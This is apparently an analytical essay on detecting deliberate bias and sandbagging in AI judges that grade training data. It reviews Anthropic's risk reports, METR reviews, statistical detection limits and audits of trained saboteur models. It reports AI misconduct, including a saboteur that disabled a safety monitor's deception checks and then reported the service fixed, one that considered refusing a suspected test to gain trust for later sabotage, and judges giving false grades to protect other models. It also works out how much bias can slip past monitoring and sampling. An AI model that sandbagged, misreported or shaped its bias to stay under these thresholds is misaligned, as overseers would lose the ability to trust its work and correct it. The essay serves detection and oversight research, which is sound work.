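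Ordinary bias also explains what researchers have seen in everyday grading. Judges change their verdicts by several points in response to familiar style or the order of the answers, so a measured bias is only weak evidence of a deliberate one. As an invented example, suppose that 1% of judges have an aim that would produce a two-point bias toward reliance, and that half of the others have the same bias by accident. Finding the bias in a judge would raise the probability that it has that aim from 1% to about 2%. The increase is small whenever accidental biases are common. Experiments in which judges gave false grades to protect other models are better evidence of a motive, but those judges knew what a particular grade would lead to.

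### How Anthropic assesses diffuse sandbagging

Anthropic's reports on diffuse sandbagging assess the earlier example of a model that does safety research slightly worse than it could. Its supposed motive is that good research might cause it to lose power. To do serious harm, the model would have to underperform very often while still performing about as well as people expected from its results elsewhere.

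For each route to harm, Anthropic rates how much reassurance several factors provide. The table shows the main ratings for diffuse sandbagging.

| Report | Model | No apparent inclination | Limits on trust in the model's work | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Strong | Moderate | Weak |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Strong | Weak | Weak |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Moderate | Moderate | Weak |

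The model's apparent lack of inclination was the only strong factor in the first two reports, and by April 2026 no factor was strong. Anthropic still rated the overall risk from Mythos Preview as very low, but higher than for earlier models. It was less confident about the model's inclinations partly because the model was more capable, including at some covert tasks. Mythos Preview also occasionally ignored instructions to get past technical obstacles, although Anthropic found no evidence that it did so for a hidden purpose.

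The factor in the fourth column changed slightly between reports. In the first two, Anthropic relied on people taking part in every critical stage of the research. In April, it emphasised that employees didn't trust the model to be reliable and therefore reviewed its work and validated important results. In the pilot report, Anthropic estimated that selective sandbagging was unlikely to more than triple the time needed for a particular experiment or safeguard. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, the figure rose from three times to four. The April report repeated that figure, but only for projects that were at least one employee's main priority.

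These limits probably offer less protection against a biased judge. A developer uses a judge for a million comparisons because people can't review them all. Anthropic wrote in February that it was not confident it could detect sandbagging from unusually poor results in one area of research, because areas differ so much in difficulty. Verdicts present a similar problem, since how often an honest judge favors a given trait depends on the kind of question.

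### How far the conclusion depends on inclination

Anthropic argues that a model would misbehave so often only if it had a persistent aim, and that such an aim would probably show up in tests or ordinary use. In the April report, it adds that more harmful sandbagging is also more likely to be detected. Rare, mild sandbagging might escape notice but would do little damage, while researchers would probably notice frequent, severe sandbagging because they pay close attention to the quality of Claude's work.

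Harm and visibility are less closely linked in grading. A judge can bias 20,000 verdicts without doing any visibly poor work, and under the assumptions used earlier, training can amplify the effect. Researchers who would notice a bad experiment might see nothing wrong with an assistant that is slightly too eager to offer more help.

The same difference affects what monitoring can establish. Anthropic's automated monitoring of Mythos Preview found dishonesty about its rule-breaking, or attempts to make the rule-breaking harder to notice, in fewer than 0.0002% of completions. This is reassuring about behaviour that a monitor can recognise in a single transcript, but a monitor would find nothing of that kind in a reversed verdict on a close pair.

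Anthropic also considers a model so cautious that it misbehaves only in ways nobody will notice for many months, even after public release. Good behaviour in use would then be poor evidence that the model was aligned. In its report on Opus 4.6, Anthropic calls such a model very unlikely at or below the current frontier, because it would expect less careful models to have failed visibly first. This reasoning is plausible for a strategy that takes skill, but less so for a slight preference among nearly equal answers, which a model could act on without much caution or foresight.

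Anthropic's later publications give mixed assessments of misalignment risk, but none describes a case of deliberate sandbagging. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, Anthropic (2026) rated alignment risk "very low" after a correction in June. *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (Axios, 2026) reports that in August the company raised its broad estimate of misalignment risk in high-stakes situations to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that internal monitoring found no instances of sandbagging or long-term strategic deception.

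The August assessment depends heavily on the claim that models lack strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine oversight without leaving evidence. In the critical commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi notes that Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false. Anthropic's evidence comes largely from tests in which models were poor at disguising their actions and at reasoning without writing down their steps. The commentator thinks the claim is probably true for now but doubts the tests, because a model with strong covert capabilities might recognise that it was being tested.

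Another objection in the commentary is that Anthropic can miss conspicuous problems. In one evaluation, models had unintended internet access 141,006 times, and Anthropic discovered this only in a later review prompted by events at OpenAI. A misconfigured test differs from a biased judge, but the example weakens the assumption that a developer would have noticed anything seriously wrong.

### Outside reviews and tests

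METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's pilot report and agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage from Claude Opus 4 was low. Its main disagreement was that a model might engage in "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that the evaluations would not reveal, though METR considered this unlikely. If a model acts on a preference without writing about it, people who read its reasoning will find no sign of that preference.

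The objection matters more for judges than for most of the dangers in the pilot report. A judge might need only a preference to favor an answer that encourages reliance, whereas a model would have to plan and carry out many steps to copy itself to an outside server and keep running there. Anthropic's August definition of misalignment, which thezvi quotes, would cover such a judge, though it doesn't make the behaviour any easier to detect. The definition includes scheming within a single forward pass, the computation by which a model produces one small piece of text, even if the output looks harmless.

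METR also reviewed the February 2026 report on Opus 4.6. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic had generally represented the evidence clearly, though more analysis would have helped in places. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that this other part of Anthropic's risk assessment did not adequately support its claim that the risk was very low. Because METR was willing to reject one of Anthropic's arguments, its agreement about sabotage carries somewhat more weight.

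The UK AI Security Institute also tested whether models would sabotage safety research, and in April 2026 it reported no clear case. This is evidence that present models are not inclined to sabotage. It is weaker evidence about biased grading, because such a test could easily miss a preference that shows up only over thousands of choices.

### Where grading fits

Anthropic does not mention grading in its descriptions of diffuse sandbagging. The closest behavior it lists is giving false conclusions on questions where the model's judgment carries significant weight by default. That would cover a judge that misled safety researchers about which of two training methods worked better. It fits the landlord judge less well, because that judge labels ordinary advice and its individual verdicts need not be poor work.

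Another of Anthropic's categories is poisoning the training data of future models, where a model writes or edits that data to try to give its successors a misaligned goal. A judge can similarly influence a successor, but by choosing between answers that other models wrote. Anthropic filters much of its training data automatically and checks some of it by hand, mainly to catch egregious material or large amounts of suspicious material. These checks would find nothing unusual in the landlord answers, because both give sound advice and the bias is only in which one the judge prefers.

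In the February report, Anthropic doubted that undetectably subtle poisoning could cause acute harm, because it "would struggle to compete with ordinary training" on unpoisoned data. The weak and inconsistent results when a judge tried to pass on its favorite animal through written choices about lists of numbers are consistent with that doubt. But Anthropic's argument is less reassuring if one judge supplies all the labels that bear on a trait, because no clean labels then compete with its bias. Even in that case, the harm might be gradual rather than acute.

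The April report also excludes cases where a successor picks up traits just from training on an earlier model's ordinary outputs, because no misaligned action causes them. By analogy, the category would exclude an accidental bias in a judge but might include a deliberate one, even if both led to identical labels.

Automated monitoring of Anthropic's internal use is also designed mainly for other behaviour. According to the August report, as quoted by thezvi, it concentrates on agents that use tools, such as those that write and run code, and also samples 0.02% of all traffic, though not consistently. A judge comparing two answers usually needs no tools. At that sampling rate, the sample would include about 200 of the million landlord verdicts, about four of them reversals, and little in any single verdict would look suspicious. To find the bias, the developer would have to compare many verdicts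 with reference labels.

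## How much checking does it take to find a small bias, compared with one flagrant verdict?

A developer needs about 4,900 reference labels for a good chance of finding a two-point bias, however many verdicts the judge has given. A sample of that size would almost certainly miss a single flagrant verdict among a million, so in this respect the small bias is easier to catch. But the developer can find it only by testing the right trait with unbiased labels, and in matters of taste nobody can be sure that the labels are unbiased.

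### Looking for flagrant verdicts

Suppose the judge prefers an answer that tells the tenant to threaten the landlord with violence. Anyone who reads the pair will see that the verdict is wrong. If a person reads a random 1% of the verdicts, the chance of catching this one is 1%. If the judge gives b such verdicts and the person reads a share c of the total, the chance of catching at least one is

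1 − (1 − c)<sup>b</sup>.

With c = 0.01 and b = 300, the chance of catching at least one bad verdict is about 95%. Random checks therefore protect well against a flagrant act that the judge repeats, but very poorly against one that it commits once. The formula assumes that the checker recognises every bad verdict. If a hurried checker misses half of them, the chance falls to 78%.

To have a 95% chance of catching a single flagrant verdict by random checks, people would have to read 95% of the million verdicts. Screening every verdict automatically would leave them much less to read. As an invented example, suppose a separate model flags 90% of flagrant verdicts and 1% of ordinary ones. People would then read about 10,000 verdicts, the same number as in a random 1% check, but would have about a 90% chance of catching the flagrant one.

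In its 2025 pilot report, Anthropic found its evidence about Claude Opus 4 strongly reassuring about harm that would require long, reliable execution and evasion, but less so about harm from one-off actions. A biased judge fits neither description well, because it acts many times but no single action has to succeed.

### Why a small bias takes thousands of labels

The landlord judge reverses one verdict in fifty. If a checker could recognise the reversals, about 150 random checks would have a 95% chance of finding at least one. But either verdict on a close pair is defensible, so a reversal doesn't look wrong.

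A single verdict is only weak evidence of bias, so it takes a long series of them to move the odds far. The biased judge chooses the reliance-encouraging answer 52% of the time and an honest judge 50%. Each such choice therefore multiplies the odds of bias by 1.04, and each choice of the other answer multiplies them by 0.96.

The developer can count the judge's choices without any labels, and over a million pairs chance hardly affects the figure of 52%. To estimate the honest rate, which is still unknown, the developer draws n pairs at random and asks careful people to choose the better answer without seeing the judge's verdict. If the honest rate is near 50%, the estimate has a standard error of 0.5/√n.

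The usual test reports a bias when the judge's rate differs from the estimate by more than 1.96 standard errors. An unbiased judge would fail this test only 5% of the time, which is the significance level. For a real bias to cross the threshold 80% of the time, which is the power, it must lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond it. The bias must therefore equal 2.8 × 0.5/√n, which gives

n = (1.4/ε)² = 1.96/ε², or about 2/ε².

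Finding a five-point bias takes 784 labels, a two-point bias 4,900, and a one-point bias 19,600. Halving the bias quadruples the number of labels needed. If a careful comparison takes five minutes, 4,900 labels take about 400 hours, which a large developer can manage but is too much to repeat for every change to a judging prompt.

This check needs no more labels for a billion verdicts than for a million. The developer can also draw the sample after the judge has finished, so a judge that behaves well whenever it suspects a test can't tell which of its ordinary verdicts people will later examine.

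Using the judge's own verdicts can somewhat reduce the number of human labels needed. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) recommends prediction-powered inference, which uses a random sample of human labels to estimate how the judge errs, then corrects its scores on everything else. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and people's, and the sample is a small part of the whole, n labels give about the same precision as n/(1 − ρ²) labels would without the judge. At ρ² = 0.4, 2,940 labels would replace 4,900. Arawjo's simulations showed a similar average gain at that level, 1.57 times.

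For an evenly split choice, ρ² = 0.4 means that the judge and the people agree about 82% of the time. They may well agree less often about tone. Pairs of AI judges in *JudgeProfile* agreed 74% of the time on average. At that rate, ρ² is 0.23 and the developer still needs about 3,800 labels. Arawjo's rule of thumb is that the judge's scores add too little to be worth using when ρ² is below 0.2.

Real biases vary greatly in how easy they are to detect. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) measured how many essays it took to establish that an AI grader consistently marked too high or too low. On a collection called ELLIPSE, the median was five essays, the smallest number tested. Elsewhere, some biases were so small compared with the variation between essays that even all the available essays were not enough to establish them. Five is probably optimistic, because the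 study used bootstrap confidence intervals, which Arawjo found were mostly too narrow in samples under 100. Even so, it is clearly much easier to detect that a grader marks far too generously than that it has a two-point preference between close answers.

### Why high agreement is not enough

Developers commonly validate a judge by measuring how often it agrees with people. This agreement rate ignores the direction of disagreements, so it can miss a small bias entirely. If the landlord judge reverses verdicts only on pairs that divide people evenly, each reversal is as likely to create an agreement with a human label as to remove one, so on average the agreement rate does not change.

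Arawjo shows with real essays how a judge can pass this check and still mislead. Six AI judges scored 860 student essays on four topics, and Arawjo averaged their scores. On 30 essays per topic, the average agreed with trained human raters at a weighted kappa of 0.66 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), which researchers conventionally call "substantial agreement". Yet the judges' scores differed between topics by an amount that chance alone would produce only about twice in 10,000 tries, while the trained raters' scores for the same essays did not differ significantly between topics.

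On a five-point scale, the judges had marked one topic about 0.15 points too high and another 0.06 points too low. When Arawjo used the 120 labelled essays to correct for the judges' errors, the false finding disappeared. Across 300 random choices of which essays to label, median agreement was a reassuring kappa of 0.63, and the corrected test gave a false alarm 5% of the time, the intended rate.

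Arawjo's simulations also found that false findings were often most common when agreement was high. On rating scales, the risk peaked at agreement of about 0.80 to 0.90 by most measures, presumably because a less accurate judge makes enough random errors to obscure its bias. For yes-or-no verdicts, higher agreement did reduce the risk, but a judge with a large bias and a kappa of 0.81 still produced false positives in about 37% of tests. The simulated judges were honest but imperfect, but the results show what a bias can do to a comparison, whatever caused it.

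### The cost of not knowing where to look

The figure of 4,900 assumes that the bias is the same everywhere. The judge might instead have a ten-point bias on a tenth of topics, perhaps those where people ask for personal advice, and none on the rest. The bias would then average one point across all topics, and the developer would need about 19,600 random labels to find it. If the developer sampled only from the biased topics, 196 labels would be enough.

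A developer who doesn't know the right topic can divide the pairs into ten equal groups and test each one. Running ten tests makes a false alarm more likely, so each test must meet a stricter standard. That raises the requirement to about 333 labels per group, or about 3,330 in total, which is still far fewer than 19,600. This saves labels only if the groups roughly match where the bias occurs. If the bias depends on something that cuts across all ten groups, such as whether the user sounds lonely, dividing by topic doesn't help.

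The developer also may not know which trait to test for. The same labels can be used to test many traits, since each label records only which answer a person preferred. But if the developer tests 1,000 traits and wants at most a 5% chance of any false alarm, the threshold for each trait rises from 1.96 standard errors to about 4.06. A two-point bias then takes about 15,000 labels to find instead of 4,900. With only 4,900, the chance of finding it falls from 80% to about 10%.

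Testing a thousand times as many traits only triples the number of labels needed, and even a million candidate traits would require only about 25,000 labels. The more serious constraints are that the list must include the right trait and that a label helps only when exactly one of the two answers has it. If that happens in a tenth of pairs, the developer needs ten times as many random labels, or a way to select the relevant pairs first.

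Arawjo gives a small practical example of how making many comparisons weakens a test. Eight prompts for sorting customer-support requests make 28 pairs. The corrected intervals ruled out the worst prompt in only 3% of random draws with 20 test items, but in 97% with 80 items.

The table shows the chance of detecting each kind of sabotage in a million verdicts, assuming that checkers recognise every flagrant verdict, that their labels are unbiased, and that a two-point bias applies to every pair.

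| Verdicts checked at random | One flagrant verdict | 300 flagrant verdicts | Two-point bias, trait known | Two-point bias, 1,000 candidate traits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 26% | 24% | 0.3% |
| 5,000 | 0.5% | 78% | 81% | 11% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 95% | 98% | 48% |
| 20,000 | 2% | over 99% | over 99% | 95% |

Checking 10,000 verdicts nearly always exposes the bias if the developer tests for that specific bias, but it nearly always misses the single flagrant verdict. A person can catch a flagrant verdict by looking at what the judge chose and objecting. To expose a bias, people must make their own choices without seeing the judge's, and someone must then compare the totals. If the checkers reported only whether each verdict was reasonable, they would probably miss the bias.

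### How much bias can stay hidden

The same arithmetic limits how many verdicts a judge could reverse unnoticed. Suppose the developer somehow knows that the honest rate is exactly 50% and counts all n verdicts. An honest judge's total varies by chance with a standard deviation of 0.5√n, so a test that flags deviations of more than two standard deviations leaves room for about √n reversals. For a million verdicts, that is 1,000 reversals, or a bias of 0.1 percentage points. The limit is approximate, since the test would still flag a bias of exactly that size about half the time.

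With a hundred times as many verdicts, the number of biased verdicts that can stay hidden grows only tenfold, and the bias that can stay hidden falls to 0.01 points. More verdicts therefore help the developer, as long as the honest rate is known with certainty.

Research on steganography, the practice of hiding a message in ordinary data such as an image, has produced parallel theorems. In *Capacity of (Imperfect) Stegosystems*, Ker (2010) considers n independent yes-or-no items, some of which are altered by a hidden message. If the number of altered items grows faster than √n, some detector becomes arbitrarily accurate. If it grows more slowly, every detector eventually does little better than guessing. Ker had earlier found the same square-root limit, in *Batch Steganography and Pooled Steganalysis*, for an inspector who combines weak evidence from many objects.

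Bash, Goeckel and Towsley (2012), in *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels*, prove a similar result for radio signals hidden in random noise: over n uses of a channel, the number of bits a sender can transmit reliably without detection grows at most in proportion to √n. They attribute the similarity to a general statistical fact, that the evidence in each observation is proportional to the square of the departure from normal. If a judge reverses a fraction ε of evenly split verdicts, each verdict provides about 2ε² nats of evidence, and n verdicts provide about 2nε². To keep that total constant as n grows, the judge must reduce ε in proportion to 1/√n, so the total number of reversals, nε, grows as √n.

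These theorems limit what can stay hidden, but they aren't evidence that any judge is hiding anything. A biased judge, unlike someone using steganography, also isn't sending a message. *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers* (Filler, Ker and Fridrich, 2009) extends the law to data in which each item depends on the one before, so the items don't all have to be independent.

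In practice, people label only a small sample, so much more bias can stay hidden. With 5,000 labels, the standard error of the honest rate is about 0.7 percentage points, which puts a bias of 1.4 points within two standard errors. That bias is about 14,000 reversals in a million verdicts. If the judge gives ten times as many verdicts and the number of labels stays at 5,000, about 140,000 reversals can go unnoticed. The square-root limit applies only if the developer labels a constant share of the verdicts.

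By the earlier formula, training at β = 0.1 with a bias of 0.1 points raises a trait from 50% of answers to 51%, while a bias of 1.4 points raises it to 64%. Checking 5,000 labels rules out the worst cases but can still miss a bias large enough to change the assistant noticeably.

### When nobody knows the honest rate

All of these limits depend on a trustworthy estimate of what an honest judge would do. *Hiding Information in Noise* (2015) explains why in terms of radio. Over n observations, the total noise varies by an amount proportional to √n, so a listener can detect a signal that adds much more than that, but only if they know the normal noise level.

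Uncertainty about the noise can break the square-root limit if the listener cannot resolve it. Sobers, Bash and colleagues (2016), in *Covert Communication in the Presence of an Uninformed Jammer*, describe earlier work in which the listener learns the noise level from quiet periods, and the limit holds. They add a second transmitter whose power changes at random, so past observations no longer reveal the current noise level, and the amount of hidden communication can grow in proportion to n. *On Covert Communication with Noise Uncertainty* (2016) finds that the rate of hidden communication can stay above zero at a low risk of detection, though it falls toward zero as that risk does. But imperfect knowledge does not always prevent detection. Ker (2010), in *The Square Root Law in Stegosystems with Imperfect Information*, shows that a parallel to the law holds for one form of imperfect knowledge.

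For a judge, the equivalent of a quiet period is a random batch of pairs with unbiased labels. If users later ask different questions, the honest rate may change, and an estimate from the old batch can be wrong by more than the bias the developer is looking for. Fresh labels on the new pairs solve this problem, unless the people who supply them are biased too.

Suppose people slightly prefer answers that end with an offer of more help because the offer seems polite, so they choose reliance one point more often than they would on careful reflection. The judge's two-point bias then looks like a one-point bias. If people's preference is two points too strong, the judge's bias disappears from the comparison, and an honest judge appears to be biased against reliance. Collecting more labels makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove the error. At 2,500 labels, a one-point error in the labels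 is already as large as the standard error, so further labels bring little improvement.

Even random mistakes by people can make an honest judge look biased when the honest rate is not 50%. If the mistakes make a true preference of 60% look like 58%, as in the earlier example of random flips, an honest judge will seem to favor the trait by two percentage points.

The number of raters matters as well as the number of labels. If raters' rates of choosing reliance have a standard deviation of five points, the average of ten raters has a standard error of about 1.6 points, however many pairs each rater labels. That is more than twice the sampling error from 4,900 labels. A hundred raters would reduce it to half a point. Arawjo warns that correction can't compensate for untrustworthy human labels or create agreement where people disagree.

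In matters of taste, honest judges may not share a single rate that a bias could be measured against. One group of thoughtful people might choose the reliance-encouraging answer 49% of the time and another 52%, with neither making a mistake. A judge could favor reliance and stay within that range, whose two ends differ by 30,000 choices over a million verdicts. The developer has to decide whose preferences the assistant should follow before anyone can measure a bias within the range.

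Some traits can be tested without labels, because the design of the test determines the honest answer. For example, an honest judge that sees the same pair of answers in both orders should choose the same one both times. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) used this test on eight judges and found that one of the stronger ones changed 14.7% of its verdicts. The same reasoning applies to any counterfactual pair that differs only in something that plainly should not matter, such as a notice about what the verdict will be used for. It does not apply to adding an offer of more help, because the offer might make the answer better.

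### Looking for the effect in the trained model

The trained model can be a better place to look than the verdicts, because training amplifies the bias. The earlier calculation had a two-point bias at β = 0.1 raising the share of answers that encourage reliance from 50% to 69%. With the same significance and power as before, the number of outputs needed from each of the two models is

7.84 × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.69 × 0.31)/0.19²,

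or about 100. Even the 1.4-point bias that could escape notice in 5,000 labels would show in about 200 outputs from each model, if training spread the trait as far as the formula predicts. A bias of 0.1 points, on the other hand, would take about 39,000.

People also have an easier question to answer in this check, because they only have to say whether an answer encourages reliance, not whether it is the better answer. Reasonable people will agree about reliance more often, though not always.

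A rise in the trait after training shows that the assistant changed, but it doesn't show that the judge was biased. Honest judges who preferred reliance 51% of the time would also have raised the trait to 60%. Training amplifies any error in the assumed honest rate just as it amplifies the bias, so the developer can't infer the honest rate from the trained model. To attribute the rise to the judge, the developer would need a second model trained on more trustworthy labels. But a developer who doesn't want an assistant that encourages reliance in 69% of its answers can correct it without first establishing what caused the rise.

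Existing tests are efficient when the developer can name the behaviour to look for. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) treats the check as a series of bets against the claim that two models behave alike. Each new batch of outputs raises or lowers the bettor's stake, and the test reports a change if the stake reaches 20 times its starting value. If the models do behave alike, the chance of a false report is at most 5% however long the testing continues, so a developer can keep testing as outputs arrive.

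Richter and colleagues tried the test on models they had fine-tuned to remove safety training, comparing the toxicity of their outputs with that of the original models' outputs. For Llama 3 8B, the test detected the least altered versions in almost 80% of runs, using up to 2,000 outputs, and larger changes took fewer outputs to detect. A developer can set a tolerance so that trivial changes don't trigger an alarm, but if the tolerance is too high, the test would miss the effect of a small bias.

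If nobody has named the trait, the developer must search for it. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that automates this search. The system gives two models the same prompts and shows about 20 pairs of their responses to a third model, which proposes a description of how the two models differ. Another model then uses the description to guess which of the two wrote each of a set of new responses. The system keeps a description only if the guesses are better than chance, after correcting for the number of descriptions tried. Proposing and testing each description cost about nine cents.

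When Pope and colleagues used a prompt to give a model one of 36 hidden personas, the system identified the persona in every run, on average from 65% of the sets of prompts. It also found that after researchers edited ten facts in a Llama model, including one about the capital of Albania, the model tended to bring up Albania and the Soviet Union on unrelated subjects.

The hidden personas were much easier to spot than the landlord judge's effect would be. Pope and colleagues measure how well a description separates two models with a score called AUC, the chance that the description correctly orders a pair of responses, one from each model. Guessing gives 0.5, and descriptions of the hidden personas averaged 0.94. A trait that rises from 50% to 69% of answers gives only about 0.6, even if the system describes it perfectly. The weakest descriptions that passed the test on real changes scored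 roughly 0.57 to 0.62, so the system might find such a rise, but not dependably.

Noticing the bias in the first place may be the harder step. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) rates a proposed difference by how often it appears in fresh pairs of responses and how often it then points to the right model. In the landlord example, half of the pairs would have exactly one response that encourages reliance, and that response would come from the trained model 69% of the time. Among 20 pairs, that would be about seven from the trained model and three from the other. A model looking for differences could easily overlook so small a gap among more obvious changes in length or format.

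The number of outputs needed also depends on the prompts. Pope and colleagues warn that their system can miss narrow or rare changes if the prompts don't bring them out. Suppose the ten-point bias on a tenth of topics reached the assistant, and the reward model had learned which topics it applied to. At β = 0.1, nearly all answers on those topics would encourage reliance, and about ten outputs from each model on those topics would be enough to show the bias. With random prompts across all topics, it would take about 1,700 from each.

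## What have audits of biased judges caught and missed?

Audits have caught biases toward traits that the auditors thought to test, and sabotage obvious enough to show in a single transcript. None of the audits below looked for a judge that deliberately shifted scores by two points to serve its own aim. The closest successes come from sport and schools, where researchers have found biases in large records of human decisions.

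### Changing one feature of the task

An auditor who suspects a particular influence can give a judge many pairs of tasks, each pair identical except for one feature, and count the verdicts that change. These counterfactual pairs need no reference labels. Suppose that naming the company behind an answer changes 2% of verdicts, always in that company's favor. A test of 1,000 pairs would show about 20 changes, all in the same direction, which would almost never happen by chance. If the judge's verdicts also vary at random, the auditor needs more pairs.

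In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) used this method on seven judges. They collected answers to 4,500 questions from nine benchmarks and made new versions of the answers that kept the content but added a favorable or unfavorable cue. One of the seven kinds of cue named either GPT-4 or GPT-2 as the author, and another claimed that 92% of reviewers had found the answer helpful or that 87% had found it unhelpful. The judges scored every version from 1 to 10.

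Unfavorable cues lowered every judge's average score, by between 0.36 points (GPT-4.1) and 0.94 points (Qwen3-14B). Favorable cues had much less effect, and some lowered scores. Llama 3.1 8B scored answers about 0.8 points higher when a note said someone had carefully revised them, but about 0.5 points lower when a note said most reviewers liked them. An auditor who looked only for inflated scores would have missed the drop, so counting changes in both directions is safer.

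The method detects a bias only if the auditor thinks to vary the cue that triggers it. None of the seven cues concerned reliance on AI, so the landlord judge could have passed all seven tests. Swapping the order of the answers would not expose its bias either, because a judge that favors reliance will choose the same answer both times.

The auditor could also change the prompt's stated purpose for the verdicts, as Lynch and colleagues did in their simulations. But a judge that always assumes its verdicts will train other models might behave the same way whatever purpose is stated.

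### Comparing the judge with a benchmark or another judge

Developers often check a judge against a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with trusted labels. *When Rubrics Backfire* reports that judges can keep their benchmark performance while their accuracy in another domain falls by up to 27.9%. A judge's good result on general questions is therefore weak evidence of how well it judges advice to tenants.

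A developer can also run a judge from another model family on the same pairs. This takes computing time but no human effort, so it can cover all million comparisons. If the other judge chose the reliance-encouraging answer 50% of the time, the landlord judge's 52% would be a clear difference, but not an unusual one. Awuni and colleagues estimated that judges favored their own family's answers by 6.7 points on average, so a developer who compared two families on many traits would probably find plenty of two-point gaps. The comparison also doesn't show which judge is at fault.

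Comparing two judges' scores mostly hides a bias they share. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, unfavorable cues lowered answers' scores by 0.94 points when Qwen3-14B was the judge and by 0.87 when Gemma 3 12B was. A developer who used Gemma to check Qwen would see a difference of less than 0.1 points and miss nearly all of the penalty. GPT-4.1 would have been a better check because its penalty was smaller, but the developer would still have missed more than a third of Qwen's.

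Deliberate bias may be easier to expose this way than accidental bias, because models from different developers often learn the same habits from similar training data but are less likely to share a secret aim. This argument is weaker if one model was trained on another's outputs or verdicts.

### Anthropic's blind search for saboteurs

A behavioural audit puts a model through many invented situations and looks for signs of bad intent. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested whether the audit that Anthropic runs before releasing a model would find a saboteur. They trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work, added two benign models, and asked a researcher to identify each of the five without knowing which was which.

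All five models came from a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that had learned internal information about Anthropic. One of the two benign models was that version, and the other had extra training on documents derived from Claude's constitution, Anthropic's account of how Claude should behave.

To create the saboteurs, the researchers instructed a model to sabotage Anthropic's work and let it plan in private before responding. They then deleted the instruction and the plan, and trained new models on what remained. Two of the saboteurs learned from examples of subtle sabotage, and one of these was also trained on invented documents in which Claude turns against Anthropic after seeing it behave unethically. The third learned from examples of a model doing as much damage as possible. The saboteurs did about as well as the benign models on several tests of ability. They mostly behaved normally on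 work unrelated to Anthropic, although some sabotage spread to other coding tasks.

An AI auditing agent called Petri then produced about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 starting instructions, using the same settings as in a real audit. Sam Bowman, who has a similar role in Anthropic's real audits and is one of the paper's lead authors, had two hours to examine the results. Bowman identified all five models correctly, putting the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each benign model. In one transcript, a saboteur had to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing. It disabled the monitor's checks for deception and self-preservation, then reported that the service was fixed.

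On its own, the automated auditor would have exposed only the saboteur trained to do maximum damage. It nearly always recognised sabotage by the other two in individual transcripts, but its overall summary left this evidence out, and their average scores were no higher than the benign models'. Each average covered thousands of transcripts, so a few damning ones made little difference, and the benign models also misbehaved occasionally. One of them gave a clearly false report while acting as a monitor, a job much like a judge's. Bowman found the saboteurs' damning transcripts by reading those with the highest scores for concerning behaviour.

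The comparison was harder than a real audit would have been in one respect, because the released version of Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved much less than any of the five models. All three saboteurs would have stood out against it on average scores alone. The comparison was easier in other respects, because the saboteurs had not been trained to hide from auditors and all of them sometimes committed obviously deliberate sabotage.

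Auditors can catch a saboteur by reading its worst transcripts when one transcript can prove sabotage, but no single verdict from the landlord judge would prove it. Treutlein and colleagues expect that auditors looking for subtle underperformance may have to study measures such as average performance across tasks. They had not seen their automated auditors do this effectively, and they left subtle underperformance to future work. Their result is good evidence that Anthropic would notice an overt saboteur, but almost no evidence about whether it would notice a two-point preference.

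Models may also behave well because they recognise a test. In one transcript, an employee pressed a saboteur to release another AI model without authorisation. In its private reasoning, the saboteur wondered whether the request was a test and noted that refusing might earn it trust and more freedom to commit sabotage later. It then refused, and an auditor who saw only the refusal would have recorded good behaviour.

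Tests are probably easier to disguise when the task is judging. A developer can build one by changing a few words in a real pair of answers, which is short, whereas an invented emergency at a company has many details that might look wrong.

### Reading a judge's reasoning and activations

Auditors discovered the saboteur's plan because they could read its reasoning. A judge's reasoning doesn't always expose its bias. Lynch and colleagues found that some judges admitted in writing that a label was false, but Gupta and colleagues found no sign in DeepSeek-R1's reasoning of why its verdicts had shifted. Many judges return only a verdict, with no reasoning to audit.

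Xu and colleagues looked instead at activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. They studied three judges with openly available weights and recorded the activations at the end of each prompt, just before the judge gave its score. For cases where a cue had clearly changed the score, they subtracted the activations for the original answer from those for the version with the cue. For each kind of cue, the differences pointed in a similar direction.

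To test whether that direction affected the scores, Xu and colleagues added it to a judge's activations while the judge was reading an unaltered answer. The score shifted as if the cue had been there. Subtracting the direction while the judge read an answer with the cue returned the score close to its original value. A random direction of the same size had at most a tenth of the effect. This is strong evidence that the direction can control the bias, though they note that the judge may also produce the bias in other ways.

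They then built a simple detector that predicts from the activations whether a cue will lower an answer's score by at least one point. They developed it on six benchmarks and tested it on three others, where it reached an AUC of 0.82 (guessing gives 0.5). A language model that read only the text reached only 0.63. A more complex detector did better on familiar benchmarks but worse on new ones, where its AUC was 0.75.

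A detector of this quality can't settle whether any single verdict is biased, but it could help people choose which verdicts to check. Suppose it worked equally well on the landlord judge's 20,000 reversals, and its scores for honest and reversed verdicts followed bell curves of the same width. If the developer set it to flag 5% of honest verdicts, it would also flag about 36% of the reversals. Of roughly 56,000 flagged verdicts, about 13% would be reversals, compared with 2% of all verdicts. The bias among the flagged verdicts would be 13 points, so the developer could detect it with about 120 human labels instead of 4,900.

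That estimate is optimistic because the detector learned from cues that the researchers had inserted. They knew which scores had changed and by how much. To train a similar detector for the landlord judge, a developer would need examples of its reversals, and nobody knows which verdicts those are.

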